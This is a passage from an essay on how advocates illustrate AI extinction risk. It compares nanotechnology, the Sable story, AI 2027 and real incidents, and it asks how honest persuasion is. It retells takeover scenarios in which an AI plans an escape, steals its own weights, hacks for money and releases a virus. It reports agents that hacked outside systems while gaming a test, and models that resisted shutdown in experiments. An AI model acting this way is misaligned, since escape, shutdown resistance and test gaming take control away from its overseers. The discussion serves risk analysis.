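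Nielsen suggests a different way to avoid naming a method. He asks people to forget about AI and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare build a device that destroys the world. He calls this a "recipe for ruin", and whether one exists is a question about physics and present-day technology. He discusses that question before asking whether a superintelligence could find the recipe.

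He likes this approach because it doesn't begin by assuming the AI has godlike powers, an assumption listeners reasonably distrust. It also helps a speaker find out where a listener disagrees. The listener might think that no such recipe exists, that an AI couldn't find it, that safeguards would keep it from the public, or that nobody able to use it would want to.

The evidence for the first step is thin. Nielsen's main illustration is Ice-9, a substance from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches into more Ice-9. Some people object that if Ice-9 were possible, the oceans would already have produced it by chance. Nielsen replies that this makes an accident unlikely but is very little evidence about whether someone could design it. He also gives a real example from about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes evolved a way to release oxygen and very likely poisoned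 much of the other life on Earth.

Ice-9 is no better established than a nanofactory, so a chemist could make the same complaint about both. But Nielsen asks a question, and a listener who answers "I don't know" can keep following the argument. A speaker who says an AI would build nanobots needs the listener to accept much more.

### *AI 2027*, a deliberately dull catastrophe

Other writers have instead told longer stories. A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with titotal about nanofactories, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, praised it as a boring story when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the story, an AI gradually develops the wrong goals during a company's internal testing. The company releases it for the usual reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit because doing so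 makes economic sense.

Alexander thinks any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, so writers should aim for *The Martian* rather than *Star Wars*, with events that seem normal given the technology. He is not a neutral judge of his own project, but the experiments on added detail partly support him, since most people easily believe that a company would release a profitable product too early.

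But the story's title includes a year. By January 2028 anyone will be able to compare the story with what happened, and many who do will remember the date better than the caveats, as Landau-Taylor says usually happens with such scenarios. On the other hand, a dated story is much easier to test than a warning about nanobots at some unspecified time, so it is less open to the charge that nothing could prove it wrong.

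### What Sable uses

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more dramatic. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable with a new technique, "parallel scaling", that lets it think across 200,000 chips at once. Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on hard math problems, and Sable begins planning its escape. Copies of Sable later steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and hack cryptocurrency accounts to pay for computers. They also recruit people, including some who believe Sable is their boyfriend.

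Sable then releases a virus that seems like a light cold and gives people cancer a month later. Governments give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and companies let barely supervised AIs do the work of the sick. Sable becomes a superintelligence only after this.

So the takeover depends mostly on hacking, money, persuasion and biology, and atomic-scale machines appear near the end. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) mentions microscopic self-replicating factories only after Sable has improved itself into a superintelligence. In Alexander's summary, Sable stops needing human workers once it has either nanotechnology or enough robots. Proving nanotechnology impossible would therefore delay Sable's independence from humans but wouldn't save them.

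Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that the scenario "isn't a prediction" (*Resources for Part II*). In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that every detail in a story about the future is another way for the story to be wrong, which is close to leplen's point about burdensome details. They think ten or a hundred stories with the same ending might be more convincing, but they had no time or space to write them. They included one because some people find the danger more real once they have pictured one path to it, but they say the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

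They also slowed the story down. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable could then easily have become a superintelligence. They consider that version entirely plausible but expected readers to find it less so.

Readers who aren't convinced can try writing an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their experience such stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically obedient or weak. The exercise can usefully reveal what an optimist is assuming, but it can't show that disaster is more likely, because a detailed happy story can also be wrong in many ways.

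### Nanotechnology moves to the website

Yudkowsky and Soares still believe in nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a long page in the book's online resources, they describe algae as solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and present Drexler's designs as a conservative estimate of what engineers could eventually build. They also describe replicators that could kill nearly everyone at once. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop such machines mainly by thinking, without a very long period of testing. The mechanosynthesis experiments took a lot of trial and error, which is a reason to doubt this.

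At the end, they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and that they left the analysis out for that reason. They deliberately wrote a takeover scenario that doesn't assume a general ability to build things atom by atom. They still think it most likely that a superintelligence would find some technology at least as powerful, after which "humanity just loses". Nanotechnology remains part of their forecast, but they now say explicitly that it isn't a premise, which leplen would presumably have considered a great improvement in 2013.

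Yudkowsky and Soares also still use the phrase "static cling" for the forces that hold folded proteins together, but they now explain in a footnote that the chains themselves have covalent backbones, which is roughly the correction titotal wanted.

### How reviewers took it

Most objections to the Sable story were about other things. Alexander disliked parallel scaling, an imaginary technique that seemed to him a convenient invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to turn dangerous suddenly, while people with more moderate views expect many AIs to improve over several years. The technique produces the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Alexander argued that if they think such a technique is likely, they should spend more time defending it, and otherwise they have rigged the story in their favour. He also thought each new twist gave readers another chance to decide that the story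 sounded crazy.

Someone in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly complained that the AI wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. The speculative technology in this story is the AI's own design rather than the weapon, as it was in the old story, so computer scientists now have the kind of doubts that leplen had as a materials scientist.

Kraus found the story engaging but many of its assumptions unrealistic. Galvanic has an AI that could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but does no real safety testing. A plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI caused it. Kraus also used the plot as a list of things to fix. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for a real Sable to steal its own weights, and better security at biology labs would make it harder to start a pandemic.

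This is Nielsen's second paradox on a small scale, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept it up to a point. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require DNA-synthesis laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous. If governments do, part of the Sable story will become less believable because people took it seriously.

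Several reviewers disliked the book's many parables more than the Sable story. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called them stilted and complained that the case rested on thought experiments instead of evidence. Grace Byron, in a *Washington Post* review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), found the "absurdist fables too plentiful". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought many of the examples didn't quite make sense. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed".

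The book was still a *New York Times* bestseller, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). Despite his complaints, Alexander would comfortably recommend it to ordinary people. Professional reviewers read many books, so they may tire of parables sooner than the newcomers Yudkowsky and Soares wrote them for.

Reviewers will remember an advocate's earlier examples even if the next book uses a better one. Yudkowsky left nanotechnology out of the argument, but David Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, still reminded *Guardian* readers of Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast for 2010. Shariatmadari added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

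The makers of AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, went further when they retold the story in a 40-minute film. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that they dropped parallel scaling. Their Sable thinks in words, as current AIs do, and runs as many separate copies. They made these changes partly to keep the film simple and partly to show that a dangerous scenario may not need a breakthrough in AI design. The film's resource page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists real studies relevant to steps in the plot, such as experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down. A sceptical viewer can look these studies up, which was not possible with "diamondoid bacteria".

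### When events overtake the story

Some examples become pointless because people turn out to be less careful than the examples assumed. Alexander recalls that around 2005, people said nobody would be stupid enough to let a dangerous AI use the internet. Those who worried about AI responded by describing elaborate hacks an AI might use to get online anyway. Companies have since connected their AIs to the internet themselves, so Alexander thinks the only reasonable answer now is "lol". Yudkowsky and Soares still discuss some of the hacks in their book, and he found that part utterly irrelevant.

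He thinks the same habit spoiled the Sable story. Its authors had spent years arguing with people who expected humans to be careful, so they made their AI gain power through hacking and a plague, even though companies might simply have handed it over.

Advocates gained a different kind of example in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped Engagious's campaign script, was the best known. Testers had asked the agents to hack, but neither company had meant them to hack real outsiders.

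Writers can use these incidents to answer part of the question that people used nanobots to answer. The incidents show that an AI on a server can affect the outside world, even against its developer's wishes, and do real damage before anyone stops it. A listener doesn't have to imagine any of this or accept a theory about machine minds. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, but neither had much reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

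These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Nobody died, and people remained in control, even though OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after the attack was over. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face case and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting to replace humanity. An optimist could fairly describe the incidents as failures that companies found, published and started to fix.

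Incidents in which AIs act outside the limits their developers set should raise a listener's estimate of the risk by a limited amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks a catastrophe requires three things: that AIs act outside those limits (probability 0.5), that such AIs try to take power from humans (0.2), and that they succeed if they try (0.2). The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the incidents convince the listener completely of the first point, the estimate doubles to 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Further incidents of the same kind can't raise it again unless they also change the listener's mind about whether such AIs would try to take power or would succeed.

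Laboratory experiments can sometimes address motives more directly. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, the reviewer admitted that a new Anthropic report suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when a negative grade would supposedly get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. The models may just have been imitating considerate people, and sparing others from punishment isn't a sinister motive. Still, the result made the reviewer reconsider a premise that the book had not persuaded them to accept.

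### Comparing the alternatives

The ratings here are my own judgements, since nobody seems to have tested these options against each other.

| Example | Vividness | What a critic can attack | Danger of publishing it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | High for those who believe it | Whether anyone could build it, and how fast | Low while nobody can | Slowly, but missed dates pile up |
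| A sentence with no method | Low | The conclusion and the signatories | None | Slowly |
| Millions of AIs using familiar means | Medium | Whether the AIs would cooperate | Low if kept general | Fairly slowly, as some routes close and others become normal |
| Nielsen's oracle | Medium | Whether a recipe for ruin exists | None for the question, extreme for an answer | Slowly |
| *AI 2027* | High | Any step, and the date | Low | Fast |
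| Sable | High | The new AI technique and the careless humans | Low as written, higher with more biology | Fairly fast |
| A real incident | High | Its relevance to extinction | Some, until people fix the weakness | Fast as news, though it stays true |

The vivid options all give critics something specific to attack, and the safest one explains very little. Familiar means and real incidents seem most useful to someone in leplen's position. He could send his colleagues an account of the Hugging Face attack without having to defend any claims about chemistry, then use Karnofsky's estimate to show how many such agents there might one day be. If a colleague asked why the agents would turn against humanity together, he would still need an argument about how training shapes an AI's goals, whatever weapon the scenario used.

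## Is it honest to choose an example because it persuades?

Suppose an advocate found out which example converts the most people. It would still be unclear whether to use it. A few days after the main argument in *For FAI* had died down, a late commenter complained that people in the thread kept mixing up two activities. Some were working out how to win public support, and others were working out what the world is actually like. The commenter separated them with a two-by-two grid:

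| | leplen was right to dismiss nanotechnology | leplen was wrong, and it merely sounded absurd to him |
|---|---|---|
| **Advocacy** | Drop the example | Drop it only if the same precautions would do either way |
| **Truth-seeking** | Show where Drexler's physics fails | Study the physics and ignore how the idea sounds |

### What each box recommends

The commenter put leplen's post in the top left. leplen had described how he would have reacted to nanobots if he hadn't read the Sequences, and he assumed he was a fairly normal reader. If he was, and nanobots are a fantasy, an advocate loses nothing by leaving them out.

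If the machines are feasible, leaving them out has a cost that leplen hadn't considered. People who joined the cause after hearing a milder story may prepare for a milder danger. They might even oppose the precautions that nanotechnology would require. An advocate who doesn't know whether the machines are feasible should drop the example if

G > q × D,

where G is the value of the extra support, q is the probability that the technology is feasible, and D is the harm done by allies who prepared for the wrong thing. If the same precautions work in both cases, D is zero.

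For truth-seekers, leplen's discomfort provides almost no evidence, even if he was right. Many people on the forum believed in nanotechnology, and to change their minds he would have had to show where *Nanosystems* goes wrong. Instead, he offered his background in materials science and the lego comparison. The commenter called that comparison a bad argument because it ignores the difference between building the first assembler and using a working one to build more.

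The last box covers the case where leplen is wrong and the forum is trying to learn. In that case, the commenter found the thread "mildly disturbing" because a friendly critic's reaction was leading readers away from a true belief. The commenter also found it ironic that leplen had objected to mixing AI with nanotechnology in a post that added political advocacy to the mixture.

The grid is useful, but its top row is unfair to advocates. The commenter described advocacy as a frame in which it's OK to say false things if they lead people to the right conclusion. leplen asked writers to choose a different example, not to say anything false. An advocate can choose among true statements without lying, and most of the difficult cases involve advocates who do this.

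### The missing "oops"

Yudkowsky had wanted leplen to say "oops" before the discussion moved from whether nanotechnology had support to whether it was bad publicity. leplen replied that the entire thread was about publicity and that he cared about AI, not nanotechnology.

He also denied that he had lost the first point. He didn't consider Drexler's work "massive support" and thought writers should avoid controversial material unless they absolutely need it. He compared nanotechnology to a standard puzzle in AI textbooks about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Yudkowsky had himself criticised that puzzle years earlier for distracting readers with politics.

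The two claims are separate, so a book full of physics can't show that nanotechnology is good publicity, and a critic can legitimately move from one claim to the other. But if the critic does this without acknowledging it, onlookers who heard the accusation may never learn that it failed, and the critic can bring it back later.

Leplen needed to concede only that *Nanosystems* contained the physics, not that the physics was right. Another participant said that replying "oops" and then making the same point about publicity would have been a big improvement. That participant had pressed the matter only because so many readers had upvoted the reply without the "oops".

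Yudkowsky's rule that people should say "oops" when they change position applies equally to his allies. The defender of the teaching aid also changed position on whether nanotechnology mattered, without acknowledging it.

### Using an example one doubts

Listeners usually assume that a speaker who picks one story out of many finds it fairly plausible. Suppose a speaker thinks nanobots have a 2% chance of working but tells a story about them because audiences respond to it. "An AI could build nanobots" may be literally true, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a sign of what the speaker expects.

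A speaker can check whether it is honest to use an example by stating their doubt about it, as in, "I don't think this particular weapon would work, but a much cleverer mind might find something like it." The speaker loses nothing by adding this sentence if the story still persuades people. If it no longer does, it worked only because they were wrong about what the speaker believed. Wiener's monkey's paw easily passes this test because nobody thinks he believed in the paw.

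The defender in *For FAI* would have passed too, since they thought nanotechnology was more likely than not to be a major factor in the future. But the defender advised using the example because it works, and an advocate who thought nanotechnology much less likely could follow the same advice.

### Leaving out what one believes

Nobody can mention everything they believe, so leaving something out isn't dishonest in itself. It becomes misleading when the missing belief would change what the listener agrees to. For example, a speaker might expect an AI to win within days but describe a takeover lasting ten years because that sounds saner. A legislator convinced by this might support annual safety reviews, which the speaker considers useless. The grid was made with this kind of mismatch in mind.

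Yudkowsky and Soares handled nanotechnology more openly. Before their book came out, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) that proposed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. The finished website discusses nanotechnology at length, so it would be hard to call this concealment.

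Yudkowsky and Soares slowed the pace of the Sable story to make it more believable, and the honesty of that choice is harder to judge. Someone who reads only the book could come away expecting events to unfold more slowly than Yudkowsky and Soares do. They explain the choice online and call the story only one possible path, which helps, but many readers will never visit the website, so a sentence of explanation in the book would be safer.

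### Simplifying until a specialist objects

A specialist can object that a simplification is false or that it hides something, and hiding something can be worse. The dispute over "static cling" was about a false description of proteins. A listener who hears the corrected chemistry can still conclude that a machine made of diamond would be tougher than flesh.

"The AI cracks protein folding and builds whatever it likes" is misleading even though it contains no false chemistry. It leaves out the gap between predicting a protein's shape and designing a factory, and a listener who learned of that gap would have no reason to expect the factory. So an advocate should ask how much of the conclusion a listener would still believe after learning what the example left out. Advocates should also avoid false statements, if only because a listener might repeat one to a chemist who knows it is wrong.

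### "Semi-literate audiences"

The defender in *For FAI* thought most of the better arguments were too hard to explain briefly, and wrote that nobody would need the nanotechnology story if people were rational agents. The story was meant to make listeners reconsider the flawed intuition that a computer can't hurt anyone without human help.

But a scenario refutes that intuition only if it could happen. A frog that survives the winter frozen refutes the claim that no animal can survive being frozen, but a mythical animal wouldn't. If nanotechnology is impossible, listeners who give up their intuition because of it have changed their minds for no good reason, even if their new view is closer to the truth. They may change their minds back when a chemist confidently tells them that nanotechnology is impossible.

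The defence also assumes that a better argument would be too difficult, which leplen doubted. He thought that once people conceded such an AI was possible, it wasn't particularly hard to convince them that it would have enormous potential for good or evil. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of ordinary minds requires one division and no chemistry. It isn't obvious that people who can follow a story about enzymes, first-stage factories and self-copying machines would be unable to follow his argument.

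Another assumption is that the speaker already knows the conclusion is right. An audience might find a mistake in the real argument, but not if it hears only a version chosen for its effect. The speaker who calls the audience semi-literate has decided in advance that its objections aren't worth hearing.

MIRI, by contrast, wants policymakers to understand the danger for themselves, because it expects them to bargain away any law they don't understand. It also says audiences know when someone is manipulating them. That is probably too generous, since participants in the AI Impacts polls rated an irrelevant argument about music among the most compelling. Still, it isn't acceptable to use a bad argument just because people fail to notice that it's bad.

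### Stories that start to feel like evidence

A speaker who tells a story often enough may also start to believe it for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky described this problem in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the fallacy as drawing real-world conclusions from "statements invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

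One of his objections was that stories can't assign probabilities to different possibilities. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%). A real novelist has to choose one. The characters may not know what will happen, but the author can't write "I don't know", so the reader gets a single path through the future with every detail filled in.

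He used bits to measure how much evidence it would take to justify starting from such a path, where each bit doubles the odds. He called the idea that AIs will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, meaning that its odds are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ before anyone looks at the evidence. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Five more bits make them 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to identify a possibility that deserves discussion, and anyone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

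Few viewers believe the films. Yudkowsky noted that people who had seen *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on the date its war was supposed to begin. But they do treat the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on some other planet. He caught himself doing the same when someone argued that brain implants wouldn't raise intelligence much, because a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a person who didn't exist. He thinks the worst effect of relying on other writers' imaginations is that people stop using their own.

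The same essay contrasts Hollywood's marching robot armies with "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers", which nobody has seen either. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he got the idea from Drexler's physics, not from wanting an exciting plot. But this defence weakens each time somebody chooses the story for its effect on listeners, because stories chosen to persuade are no more representative of the future than stories chosen to sell cinema tickets.

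Repeating a story could then considerably distort the speaker's own estimate of how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker gives a nanotechnology takeover a 20% chance. Telling the story is not evidence, since the speaker would tell it whether or not it were true. But if each telling makes it feel more familiar and multiplies the speaker's odds by 1.2, ten tellings will raise the 20% to 61%. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in advocates, but it is believable, because in Carroll's election experiment imagining a candidate's victory just once made people think it more likely.

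### Testing messages for effect

A group can go wrong even if no one in it believes a story too strongly. Suppose a campaign has 20 possible arguments, 12 sound and 8 unsound. It polls the public on all of them and keeps those that persuade. Perhaps it keeps 3 of the sound ones and 4 of the unsound ones, since an argument that doesn't have to fit the facts can be simpler and more exciting. (These numbers are invented too.) Of the seven arguments left, 57% are unsound, compared with 40% at the start, even though nobody lied and every poll was accurate.

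Message tests like the Seismic Foundation's measure which messages would make people act. They aren't designed to catch persuasive messages that are false, so somebody has to check for those separately, preferably before the test. If the campaign had thrown out the eight unsound arguments before polling, it would have ended up with three sound arguments. It would also have lost four unsound ones that persuade people, which a group that believes it is saving the world will find hard to accept.

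MIRI has a partial safeguard. It wants to keep talking to very technical audiences because it thinks only they can hold it to a high standard, and it looks for writers who can restrict themselves to valid arguments. But it also wants those writers to share its perspective, and people who already agree with a conclusion are less likely than outside critics, such as titotal, to spot a weak argument for it. Those critics can only help if MIRI listens to them.

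### Plain speaking and "weirdness points"

Advocates also disagree about how many strange things to say. In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014), Hurford, who now uses the name Peter Wildeford, argued for saying few. People are less likely to believe an idea that sounds weird, even with overwhelming evidence, and one weird belief makes everything else about a person seem weird. Conversely, someone who is normal in most ways can make an unusual belief seem more normal. Hurford therefore advised treating weirdness as a limited currency, a concept similar to what social psychologists already called "idiosyncrasy credits".

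Hurford credited weird people with starting important social movements, and wasn't telling people to be conventional. Hurford called the post's evidence decent but "not great", and suggested market research on how weird particular beliefs seem to outsiders.

MIRI rejected this kind of advice in the strategy it published in May 2024. Several people had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic, to hoard "status and credibility points" and to avoid using any on being weird. MIRI chose instead to tell "the truth as we know it". It wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and doubts that a softened message could get governments to do anything so drastic. It adds that many other groups already take the pragmatic approach, and that audiences are numb to ordinary politics. It accepts that, in the short term, some people may discount what it says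 or stop inviting it.

MIRI also says that many people at the pragmatic organisations agree with it in private and give a watered-down version in public. It names nobody, so readers can't check. If the charge is accurate, its seriousness depends on whether those people deny their real opinion when asked, which would be dishonest. Hurford's advice only requires them not to bring it up, which is compatible with honesty.

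The two policies are more similar than they look, at least on nanotechnology. A speaker who follows Hurford could use up the audience's tolerance for strange ideas on the claim that AI may kill everyone, and so leave out nanobots. MIRI's leaders did roughly that with their book, stating the conclusion bluntly in the title and moving the strangest technology to the website. leplen objected to making the argument stranger with a detail that the conclusion didn't need, but not to the alarming conclusion itself.

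In his review of the book, Alexander wrote that both sides sincerely believe what they say and don't want to adjust it for publicity, but that each "coincidentally" thinks its own message is better publicity. The moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with academia, industry and government, while MIRI expects the public to be sick of cautious language and ready for a clear warning.

Both could be right about different audiences. A less flattering explanation is that people find it easy to believe their favourite message works. That belief is also comfortable, because it spares them from choosing between saying what they think and persuading people. MIRI says it speaks plainly because it thinks this has the best chance of success, and that it will update its strategy as it learns. If a good experiment showed that a milder warning won more support for a shutdown, MIRI's stated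 reason would favour the milder warning, and it would need a different reason to keep speaking plainly.
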